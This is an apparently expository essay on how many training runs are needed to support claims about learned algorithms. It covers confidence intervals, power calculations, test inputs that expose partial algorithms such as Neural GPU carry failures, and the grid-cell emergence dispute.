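The usual calculation assumes that runs are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability *p*. If *s* out of *n* runs succeed, p̂ = *s*/*n* estimates *p*, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. A method for 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain *p* in about 95% of experiments.

Many textbooks use p̂ ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works badly for the numbers of runs that are common in this field. For four successes out of five it gives 45% to 115%, and for five out of five it gives 100% to 100%, as if five runs had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

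(p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For four out of five runs, p̂ is 0.8 and *z*² is 3.84. The first two terms sum to 1.184, the term after the ± sign is 0.520, and the divisor is 1.768. The interval therefore runs from 0.664/1.768 to 1.704/1.768, or 38% to 96%. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, gives the formula and notes that its usefulness doesn't depend strongly on *n* or *p*.

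*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) compares the methods by how often each interval contains the true rate, averaged over all possible rates. With five runs, the textbook interval did so 64% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.5%. A third method, the exact interval, did so 99% of the time, so it is wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval is less reliable when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. With ten runs and a true success rate of 98.2%, it contains the true rate only about 83.5% of the time. The exact interval is safer when almost every run succeeds.

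Even large experiments leave some uncertainty. If 100 of 200 runs succeed, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 43% to 57%. The hundreds of seeds that Zhao and colleagues used are therefore enough to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 70%, but not from one of 53%.

If no run fails, there is a simpler calculation. Suppose the true failure rate is *f*. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

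*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher failure rate would produce an unbroken series of successes less than 5% of the time. The same equation gives the number of runs it takes to find something rare. An outcome with probability *q* appears at least once in *n* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The last column of this table uses a rate of 5.5%, the figure for Neural GPU runs that handle long carries:

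| Runs | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fail | Chance of seeing a 5.5% outcome at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 43% |
| 20 | 14% | 68% |
| 53 | 5.5% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 97% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation to the upper bound. It gives 5% for 60 runs.

These calculations work in the other direction too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, one calculation concerns a condition in which all eight runs fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 37%. (The study uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. The formula above puts the whole 5% at one end and gives 31%.)

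The number *n* has to be the number of independent training runs. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out, a single run still counts as one when its network is tested on 200 questions or measured at several checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues trained 15 networks by combining three sets of initial weights with five data orders, so their runs may not be fully independent either. If the initial weights decided the outcome entirely, the five networks that shared a set would all succeed or all fail, and the experiment would contain only three independent results. If the weights had no influence, it might contain up to 15, depending on the effect of the shared data orders. Giving every run new initial weights and a new data order is better for estimating a success rate, while a crossed design like theirs is better for finding out which of the two matters.

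### What "5 of 5 runs succeeded" supports

Five successes in five runs prove that the method can work, but one success would be enough to prove that. They barely support the claim that it works more often than not. If exactly half of all runs succeeded, five out of five would succeed about 3% of the time.

Five successes in five runs don't show that a method works reliably. If the true success rate were 80%, five runs would all succeed 33% of the time. The two-layer counting networks in the study by Zhao and colleagues failed in about one run in four, and even at that rate, five runs would all succeed 24% of the time. After five successes, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 55% by the formula for an unbroken series, while the two-sided 95% interval starts at 57% by the Wilson method and 48% by the exact method. None of these excludes a failure rate of 40%.

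The same limit applies to claims about mechanism. If a researcher examines all five networks and finds the same algorithm in each, a second algorithm could still arise in up to 45% of runs. If it arises in 5.5% of them, the researcher had only a one-in-four chance of finding it. Five matching networks are therefore weak evidence for universality, even within a single architecture.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher decided in advance to do five runs and counted all of them. If a researcher trained eight networks and reported only the five that worked, the correct interval is the one for five out of eight, 31% to 86%. Readers cannot make this correction unless the paper gives the number of attempts. The interval also does not account for changes in conditions that were the same in all five runs. Cai and colleagues used one dataset for all their seeds, so an interval calculated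 from those runs would apply only to new initial weights with that dataset. The success rate with another dataset could be different.

To support a claim that at least 95% of runs succeed, a researcher would need 59 successes in a row. One failure doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the number of runs needed.

### Comparing two success rates

Researchers often want to show that one architecture or training method succeeds more often than another. With five runs of each, only extreme results are convincing. If one method succeeds in all five runs and the other in two, randomly distributing the seven successes among the ten runs would produce a split at least this uneven 17% of the time. For five successes against one, the corresponding probability is just under 5%.

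To plan a larger comparison, a researcher chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and the power, which is the chance of detecting it if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of seeds is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *V*/δ²

where *V* is the variance between seeds (the square of the standard deviation) of the difference between the two methods. Halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds.

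Reveron-Fonseca used this formula in an audit, published in October 2026, of a common kind of experiment. The task comes from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and the agent has to find and pick up a red ball while seeing only part of the grid. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and one without, each from the same 30 seeds. By the end of training, the network with memory succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes on average, and the one without in 58.9%. Reveron-Fonseca also counted a run as having "acquired" the task if its success rate was at least 75% at two consecutive checks during training. Of the 30 runs with memory, 26 acquired the task, and none of the 30 runs without memory did.

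Reveron-Fonseca estimated from these runs that a researcher needs 11 seeds to detect a 10-point gap by comparing average final scores, and 93 by comparing the shares of runs that acquired the task. Both figures depend on the variances in this experiment, and neither transfers easily to experiments on learned algorithms.

The figure of 93 seeds corresponds to a variance of about 0.118. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.116 for 26 successes out of 30. The network without memory never learned the task, so it added no variance. The calculation therefore applies the variance from an experiment with an 87-point gap to a hypothetical 10-point gap. If the gap were 10 points, with success rates of 87% and 77% for example, both networks' results would vary. If those results were independent, the variance would be about 0.294 and the comparison would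 need about 230 seeds.

Using the same seeds for both networks could reduce that number, but only if a seed that helps one tends to help the other. Zhao and colleagues note that the same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so there is little reason to expect much benefit when the architectures differ. For independent runs, *V* is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), and the formula gives these numbers:

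| Success rates | Runs needed for each method |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 |
| 60% and 90% | 29 |
| 20% and 80% | 7 |

The formula is only approximate, and for very small numbers of runs it is wise to add a few more.

In the audit's task, agents choose their actions partly at random, so the same network can do well in one test and badly in the next. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory, and this noise accounted for 76% of the variation in verdicts. Replaying each network three times and averaging the verdicts reduced the number of seeds required from 93 to 46. A network that always gives the same answer to the same sum has no such noise when the test questions are fixed, so repeating the test would not help. Its verdict still has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), all of which comes from training.

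The figure of 11 seeds is too low for a different reason. Final scores in the audit were close together, with standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points. If half of the networks score 0% on long inputs and the other half score 100%, the standard deviation is 50 points, and comparing average scores takes as many runs as comparing success rates. Comparing averages takes fewer runs only if the outcomes form a single, fairly narrow cluster. A pilot with about two dozen seeds would often show whether they do.

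A researcher can also estimate power by simulation. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), which compares a new training method with four others, found no significant difference on one task with five seeds. The experimenters then used the variation between those seeds to simulate thousands of experiments. If the other methods' worst errors were really 1.5 times as large, an experiment with five seeds would have detected the difference only 33% of the time, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for fifteen. They then ran fifteen seeds and found significant differences from all four methods. Because the simulation can contain only outcomes that appeared in the first five runs, it will overestimate power if a rare kind of failure was absent from them.

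Failing to find a difference is also poor evidence that two methods are equally good. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, studied how many runs it takes to show that two methods are equal within a stated margin. They re-examined an experiment with two runs per method and a margin of 0.01 on an accuracy-like score with a maximum of 1. Two runs per method would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, it would have taken twelve runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Comparing success rates takes far more runs. If two architectures both learn an algorithm in 90% of runs, the standard approximation is that each needs about 155 runs for an 80% chance of showing that their success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points.

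## Choosing test inputs that expose a partial algorithm

A success rate depends on the test inputs as well as on the networks. Suppose a network adds decimal numbers by working out each digit of the answer from only that digit's column and the two columns to its right. Most of its answers are right, but for 4995 + 7 it gives 4002 instead of 5002, because the carry from the units column has to pass through two 9s to reach the thousands. The network has learned a partial algorithm, a definite procedure that fails on one kind of input, and it passes any test that contains few inputs of that kind. The Neural GPU is a well-documented example of this.

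### The original claim

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, introduced the Neural GPU as a network that could learn procedures such as long multiplication from examples. They regarded the ability to handle inputs of any size as essential to an algorithm, and designed the network accordingly. Its input symbols go into a grid of cells, and each cell holds a list of numbers. The network then updates the whole grid *s* repeatedly:

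new *s* = *u* ⊙ *s* + (1 − *u*) ⊙ tanh(*U* ∗ (*r* ⊙ *s*) + *B*)

*u* = σ(*U*′ ∗ *s* + *B*′)

*r* = σ(*U*″ ∗ *s* + *B*″)

The symbol ∗ denotes convolution, which combines each cell with its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere in the grid. The gate *u* sets how much of its old content a cell keeps, and *r* sets how much of that old content is used to calculate its new content. Training adjusts the *U*s and *B*s. The number of updates grows with input length while the number of weights stays at about 30,000, so the same trained network can run on numbers of any length.

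Kaiser and Sutskever trained Neural GPUs on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested them on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. They found no errors in addition or multiplication, and technical limits kept them from testing much longer numbers. A conventional recurrent network got 73% of 25-bit sums right but none of the 100-bit sums.

These results came from the best of many networks. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks for each task, with different settings and seeds, and reported that usually only a few worked without error at 2,000 bits. The claim was therefore only that some network had learned the algorithm, and it depended on whether any of those few had learned all of it.

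### Success on random sums, failure on long carries

Price and colleagues tested the Neural GPU more systematically. For each version of the network they trained about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, or roughly 195 runs, and counted the share with an error rate below 1%. An answer with one wrong digit counted as an error. The size of a network here is the number of filters, meaning how many numbers each cell holds:

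| Filters | Runs that succeeded on training data | Runs that succeeded on much longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70% | 41% |
| 128 | 99% | 53% |
| 256 | 100% | 53% |

The percentages pool all 13 tasks, so they don't give the success rate for addition. With 24 filters, batch normalization, a common aid to training, raised the training success rate from 70% to 85% but lowered the success rate on longer inputs from 41% to 26%.

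Price and colleagues tested addition networks on sums constructed to have long carries. Even networks that did well on random 100-digit sums typically failed once a carry had to pass through more than about 20 binary places. With decimal numbers, most stopped working reliably once a carry had to pass through more than six places.

### How many long carries a random test contains

A single carry passes through k binary places with probability 2^−k, because each column passes it on only if exactly one of the column's two digits is 1. If each sum had only one carry, a test of 10,000 sums would contain, on average, about 0.01 carries through 20 places.

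A long sum has many columns where a carry could start, so this figure is too low. Suppose that both numbers have *n* digits and that every digit is random and independent of the others. A binary column starts a carry if both digits are 1, which has probability 1/4, and there are *n* − *k* columns from which a carry could pass through *k* more. The expected number of such carries in *N* sums is

*N* × (*n* − *k*) × 1/4 × 2^−*k*

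For decimal numbers, 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 10 or more and start a carry, and 10 of them add up to 9 and pass one on. The formula becomes

*N* × (*n* − *k*) × 0.45 × 10^−*k*

These are the expected numbers in 10,000 random sums of 100-digit numbers:

| Carry passes through at least | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 places | 15,000 | 43 |
| 6 places | 3,700 | 0.4 |
| 8 places | 900 | 0.004 |
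| 10 places | 220 | 0.00004 |
| 20 places | 0.2 | practically 0 |

A network adding decimal numbers that failed whenever a carry passed through four or more places would get 99.6% of these sums right, enough to meet a 99% criterion. One that failed whenever a carry passed through seven or more places would score 99.9996%. A random test would need about seven million sums for a 95% chance of including even one decimal carry through eight places, but a researcher can test that case by constructing a single sum.

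Testing on longer random numbers helps surprisingly little. By the same formula, the longest carry typically passes through about two places in a sum of two 20-bit numbers and about nine in a sum of two 2,000-bit numbers. Random test numbers 100 times as long as those in training therefore produce longest carries that are only four or five times as long.

### What 1,121 runs found

Since a few networks in every batch generalized better than the rest, Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds. For each run, they recorded the carry length at which the network started getting more than half of the sums wrong. The results fell into two groups, as length generalization often does across seeds. In 94% of runs, the limit was between seven and nine digits. Nearly all the others, 5.5% of the total, had limits of at least 33 digits. About 1% had limits of at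 least 52, and the highest was 112.

A random test would hardly ever separate these groups, because only about one random 100-digit sum in 240,000 contains a carry through seven or more places. The best run shows that the architecture can handle much longer carries than it usually learns to. Even that run had a limit, and the measure is lenient, since a network that gets 40% of the sums wrong still counts as within its limit. Price and colleagues extrapolated that finding a network able to carry through 1,000 digits would take about 200 million runs. A power law fitted to their published figures gives a few million, so the estimate is very rough, but either number of runs would be impractical.

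Adding long carries to the training data didn't solve the problem either. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that. The networks usually learned to handle carries of length 20 but not of length 30, so a test limited to 20 digits would have made the problem look solved.

### Failures on easy inputs

The networks also failed on inputs that require no carrying. One network multiplied random 100-digit numbers with an error rate below 1% and gave 2 × 2 = 4, but when Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of each 2, it returned a long string of wrong digits. One trained network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way. A person would find these inputs easy, but they were as rare as the longest carries because random 100-digit numbers practically never start with 99 zeros.

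The two faults also differed in how consistently they appeared across seeds. Each network failed on its own set of padded pairs, and averaging several networks removed those errors, but all of them failed on long carries. A fault that varies from run to run may be an accident of training, while one that appears in every run suggests that the networks share a procedure with the same gap, although confirming this requires examining their weights.

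Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, redesigned the network and got nearly 100% of bits correct in all five runs when multiplying 200-bit numbers, ten times as long as those in training. When they counted whole answers on 2,000-bit numbers, the best of the five networks got 19 out of 1,024 wrong. Most of the networks also made a few errors on short numbers, sometimes on training examples. Freivalds and Liepins held that a network has truly inferred an algorithm only if it works at any length "without a single error", and acknowledged that theirs did not. They hoped that training more networks might produce a perfect one. The 1,121 runs on addition give reason to doubt this, though they used the older design.

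### What different tests can rule out

No single type of test would have found all these faults. A researcher can combine several:

| Test inputs | What a perfect score counts against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length as in training | Memorized answers and common errors | Errors on rare inputs |
| Random, longer than in training | Procedures tied to the training length | Errors on rare inputs |
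| Structured, such as long carries | The particular fault the designer had in mind | Faults nobody thought of |
| Every input up to some size | Any error up to that size | Errors on larger inputs |

Random inputs are the right choice for estimating an error rate. If a network gets 10,000 random sums right, its error rate on such sums is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This rate is an average, and current benchmarks still rely on it. Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. A network that failed on every carry through three or more places would score about 99.7%. The contest's checking program also tests ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries, but a network could get all ten wrong and still qualify.

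In *MicroAdder*, one entrant, Zarechnev (2026), trained a network with only 57 weights that got all 10,010 cases right. Long carries had caused problems in training as well as in testing. A slightly larger version succeeded on about one seed in ten at first, then on three out of three after the training data included a larger share of long carries and a new schedule for phasing them out. Three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

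A random held-out set can be an even weaker test than it looks. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, randomly split the 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers into 80% for training and 20% for testing. A simple program that only collected the rules for single columns (two digits and an incoming carry give one digit and an outgoing carry) got every test sum right, because all the rules it needed appeared in the training set. When the test set was made up of sums with sustained carries, the program got none right. A high score on the random split is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle combinations that training left out.

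Inputs outside the training range are most informative when the researcher records which ones fail, rather than only how many. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, trained a transformer to add numbers between 500 and 1,500 and tested it on numbers from 0 to 2,500. It got about 13% of the test sums right. A grid plot of the results showed that when at least one input was outside the training range, the transformer was correct only for sums between 1,000 and 3,000, the range of answers in the training data. It could combine unfamiliar numbers, but it didn't produce answers of an unfamiliar size.

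Changing the format can also move familiar numbers outside the range of training. Shintani trained small transformers on all 10,000 two-digit sums. They got 92% right on average, but only 0.08% when the same sums had an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007 = 0056. These networks had learned rules for digits in particular positions, and the extra zero shifted every digit. Like the Neural GPU's failure on 2 × 2, this failure is unrelated to the difficulty of the sum.

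**Structured inputs** work best when they are based on a guess about what the network might be doing. The one-layer transformer in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) handled simple carries but not those that cascade through several columns. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sorts digit pairs into those that certainly produce a carry, those that certainly don't, and those that add up to 9, where a carry depends on the columns to the right. Two 10-digit numbers have only 3^10 = 59,049 possible patterns of these three types, so a researcher can try several sums for every pattern. A perfect score would be strong evidence against any fault that depends only on how carries start, pass and stop, but the test could still miss a fault tied to particular digits.

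Accuracy doesn't always collapse on structured tests, and passing one justifies some confidence in a network. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000. On three-digit numbers chosen so that every column produced the largest possible carry, accuracy was 99.99% for two numbers, 99.48% for three and 95.17% for four. Carries can't travel far in three-digit numbers, so these results don't test long carries. The study found a much larger gap in sorting. A network trained on random numbers below 10,000 sorted such numbers perfectly, but when the numbers shared their first three digits, its accuracy in comparing the last digit stalled at around 70%. Four random numbers seldom share their first three digits, so training rarely required the network to compare the fourth.

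The pattern of errors can also suggest which step fails. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, and the best got 89% of the products right. Most remaining errors were in the two middle digits, where the carries are largest, and almost all were off by exactly one. A slightly wrong carry would produce an error of one, but so would a small slip if the network represents digits as points on a circle. The errors therefore narrow down the possible faults but don't show which one occurred.

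Exhaustive testing is the only behavioural test guaranteed to expose a partial algorithm. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) explain why in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They define a certificate for a function *f* as a set of examples such that any candidate function that agrees with *f* on the whole set agrees with it everywhere. The size of the smallest certificate depends on which candidates are allowed. For circuits of threshold units with at least two layers, they proved that allowing one more unit than *f* needs can make every certificate exponentially large. The extra unit can detect one particular input and reverse the circuit's answer to it. Such a circuit exists for every input, so a test that skips an input would miss the circuit that is wrong only on that input. They proved a similar result for transformers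 with one extra attention head.

Such a circuit is a worst case that training might never produce, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, 150 each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. All of them passed two strict checks. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and tested every pair with the correct sum and with each version of that sum that had one bit changed. On a much larger set of unseen pairs, 1 of the 8-bit networks, 10 of the 10-bit networks and 44 of the 12-bit networks still made errors. The faulty networks typically made only a handful of errors each, and mostly on different inputs from one another.

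Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten faulty 10-bit networks. Random sampling would have needed about 3.01 million of the 3.15 million available examples for a 95% chance of catching all ten. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tried a structured subset of the examples: the correct sums and those with one of the three highest bits changed. This subset contained 80% of the error locations for 12-bit numbers in a fraction of the examples, but one faulty network made no errors on it. Unlike the Neural GPU's trouble with carries, these faults were too scattered for a test designer to anticipate.

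### Algorithms with a length limit

A procedure with a length limit is arguably still an algorithm, just as an ordinary computer chip can add even though it handles at most 64 bits in one operation. Quirke and colleagues take this view in practice. They describe an exact procedure for adding numbers of a fixed length and trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of at most 15 digits. They enriched 60% of the training data with rare cases such as long carries, and 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Adding more examples of long carries had not been enough in a one-layer network, but it was effective once the network had a second layer. The Neural GPU experiment was a harder test because its carries were longer than any in training.

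The reply is sound if the claim states the limit and the network works everywhere within it. Fewer than ten errors in a million is close to that standard, but the error rate depends on the test questions. On random 10-digit sums, a network that failed on every carry through six or more places would make only about two errors in a million. A claim about 10-digit addition therefore needs a test that includes carries through all ten columns.

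The reply doesn't support the original claim about the Neural GPU, which concerned inputs of any size. The typical network in the 1,121 runs doesn't have a simple length limit either. It adds most 100-digit numbers correctly and fails on others of the same length, depending on the carries they contain. An accurate and testable claim would be that such a network adds numbers whose carries stay below about seven digits. The reply is harder to apply to the network that failed on 38 of the 100 padded pairs. Its errors follow no stated boundary, so the only accurate description of where it works would be a list of the inputs it gets right.

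## Whether the result survives a change of architecture or training settings

The 1,121 addition runs of the Neural GPU differed only in their seeds. An experiment that varies only the seed covers one network design and one set of training settings, however many runs it includes. Researchers choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training. They include the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights), the width of the network, and the output encoding (the form in which the network must give its answer).

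A success rate measured over many seeds applies only to the learning rate, width and encoding used in those runs, so a finding can hold for every seed and still vanish when one setting changes. Madsen and Johansen's multiplication unit succeeded in almost every run with one training range and in none with another. Architecture can matter as much. None of Zhao and colleagues' networks added long numbers well with fewer than three layers, and a small design change can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for modular addition.

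### The claim that grid cells emerge from the task

A long dispute in neuroscience concerns this kind of dependence on architecture and training settings. Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain that helps with navigation. Each one fires whenever the animal is at a point of a regular triangular lattice, so the six nearest firing spots form a hexagon around each spot. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module share a lattice spacing, which grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Many neuroscientists think the cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

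Several groups trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step of a sequence to the next, to do path integration. The network receives a starting position and a series of velocities, and has to output its position at each step. When plotted against position, the activity of some units looked like that of grid cells. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2018 that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation of the pattern in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), and wrote in a later version of the theory that grids "arise generically" in such networks.

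A hexagonal pattern is a way of representing position, not a complete algorithm. But the claim has the same form as many claims about learned algorithms, that training a network on a particular task will produce a particular internal structure. If it were true, it would also suggest why brains have grid cells.

### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how likely a network trained on path integration is to have grid cells. Using code from the earlier papers, they trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the seed, the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the output encoding and several other settings.

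They applied one criterion to the task and another to the pattern. A network had learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm. For the pattern they used a grid score, which measures six-fold symmetry. The researcher compares a unit's activity map with shifted copies of itself, which produces a second map, and then correlates that second map with rotated copies. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, give the standard formula:

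grid score = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

Here each ρ is the correlation after a rotation by the angle in its subscript, in degrees. A hexagonal lattice looks the same after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. A unit with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 at the first two angles and a highest correlation of 0.2 at the others would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 but counted a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit passed. This was lenient, since a unit with one triangular patch of activity can score highly without any repeating pattern.

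Most of the networks learned the task, but few had even one such unit. Schaeffer's summary of the paper puts the share below 10% of the networks that had learned to path integrate. That share depends on the mix of settings in the search, so it is not a success rate for repeated runs under one condition. The search concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before, which should have raised the share. The low share still refutes the claim that networks that solve the task generally develop grid cells.

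The output encoding made the biggest difference:

| Output encoding | What the network has to produce | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | None |
| Polar | A distance and an angle | None |
| Gaussian | Activity of many output units, each peaking at its own place | None |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, with a dip around each peak | Rare, and only for certain strengths of the dip |
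| Difference of softmaxes | A dip again, but with each bump rescaled before the subtraction | Yes, for suitable widths |

Researchers describe the output units in the last three rows as artificial place cells, after neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The dip comes from subtracting a broad bump from a narrow one:

activity = α_E exp(−*d*²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−*d*²/2σ_I²)

where *d* is the distance from the unit's preferred place, the αs are the heights of the bumps and the σs their widths. Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the dip matters. During training, the network tends to amplify whichever spatial frequency is strongest in the correlations between its target outputs. With a plain Gaussian, the strongest frequency is zero, which corresponds to no repeating pattern at all. Subtracting the broad bump weakens the low frequencies and can leave a peak at some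 frequency *k*\*. In one dimension,

*k*\*² = 2/(σ_I² − σ_E²) × ln(α_I σ_I³ / α_E σ_E³)

If the broad bump is too weak, the logarithm is negative and there is no such peak. Otherwise the pattern repeats every 2π/*k*\*, a distance the researcher in effect sets by choosing the bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in their networks, where grid spacing rose steadily with the width of the target bumps.

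They also tested how well the theory predicts which settings work. No lattice appeared with settings where the theory rules one out, but most networks didn't learn one even where the theory predicts that most should. In a dense search of the region where the theory allows a lattice, only one run in 1,086 had better grid scores than networks trained on the difference of softmaxes. That is a high bar, so other runs may still have had some grid cells. Two further runs with the same settings as the successful one but different seeds scored poorly. One success in three seeds is compatible with a true success rate of 6% to 79%, so we can't tell from this how reliable those settings are. We can't firmly rule out the other settings either, because three failures in three runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

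The earlier papers left out one of the choices that determined whether grids appeared. Their text described a difference of Gaussians with both heights equal to 1, but their code computed a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version in the text, no grids appeared. Anyone who had rewritten the experiment from the papers alone would probably have failed to reproduce the grids, with any number of seeds.

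### The reply, and the state of the dispute

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that the new results agreed with their theory, because grid cells emerge "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and don't emerge when it predicts they should not. This is a serious defence, since a theory that predicts which settings will work is more useful than a list of settings that happened to work. But it defends a narrower claim than the original, which was that networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells. The claim now includes the condition that the networks' target outputs have a certain frequency structure. The summary points of the 2023 journal version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, still list only path integration and nonnegative firing as conditions,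 although its short abstract for general readers mentions the dip.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered with further runs in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. One disagreement concerned the width of the target bumps. The reply had shown that grids survive widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas the 2022 paper had searched from 8 to 20 cm and found them fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wide search with 4,096 units, the network size used in the reply, instead of the original 1,024. Grids still depended strongly on the width, so network size doesn't explain the disagreement. The choice of range may explain much of it, since grids that appear only within a centimetre of 12 cm would look robust in the narrow search and fragile in the wide one. The two sides do seem to contradict each other at 11 and 13 cm, where Schaeffer's summary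 reports that the networks already did badly.

The other disagreement was about plain Gaussian targets. Sorscher and colleagues had released code that produced square lattices from them, using a more complex network with heavy dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimizer, the lattices disappeared, but the networks still tracked their position as well as before. They also point out that Sorscher and colleagues had obtained grids from networks that receive no velocity signal and so can't path integrate, which means the task can't have caused the grids in those networks.

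Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the literature and take a position between the two sides. They call the need for finely tuned parameters "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use those parameters. They think the choice of target is a bigger problem for the theory. Plain Gaussians fit real place cells better than bumps with a dip, and there is no evidence for the link between place cells and grid cells that the theory requires. The theory also assumes that place cells as a population treat all locations alike, which is unlikely in real brains according to *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023).

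In Dorrell and Whittington's account, path integration does contribute something. Networks that only have to reproduce the dipped targets learn grids in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which nobody observes in animals. Training the networks to path integrate as well aligns the grids, as in a real module. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they have to path integrate, encode position well and respect biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates. Several models with different mathematical forms support this, though it is still unclear exactly which conditions are necessary, especially for the standard recurrent networks in the dispute. Even in those networks, the grid cells may not be used for path integration. In some of them, units with striped patterns seem to track position, and the network can work without its grid cells. Dorrell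 and Whittington have their own theory in which path integration is central, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* thought their review read at times like an opinion piece for that view.

### Designs for testing settings

Changing one setting at a time, starting from settings that work, is the least compute-intensive way to look for this kind of dependence. Testing *k* settings with *m* values each takes 1 + *k*(*m* − 1) runs per seed, or 28 runs for three settings with ten values each. The 2023 test of the dropout network used this design, which suited its purpose because a single change that removes the pattern is enough to show that the pattern depends on that setting.

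Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of settings. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that another navigation network developed hexagonal grids only with both a low learning rate and strict gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step. With higher learning rates, square grids began to appear. A researcher who started with a high learning rate and no clipping, then changed each setting separately, would not have seen hexagonal grids and might have concluded that neither setting mattered.

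A full grid tests every combination of the chosen values, so it would catch this. With *m* values for each of *k* settings, it takes *m*^*k* runs, which is 1,000 for three settings with ten values each and a million for six. It can also miss patterns that appear only between the chosen values. If a pattern appears only for widths between 11.5 and 12.5 cm, a search at 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 cm will miss it, whatever the other settings are.

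Random sampling draws every setting from a stated range for each run. A thousand random runs cover a thousand different widths, whereas a 10 × 10 × 10 grid covers ten. In the example above, 20 random widths between 8 and 20 cm would have an 82% chance (1 − (11/12)²⁰) of including at least one that works, provided the other settings were suitable. Because the runs are independent draws, the intervals for success rates also apply to them. If none of 60 random runs shows the pattern, it probably appears in less than 5% of runs drawn from the same ranges.

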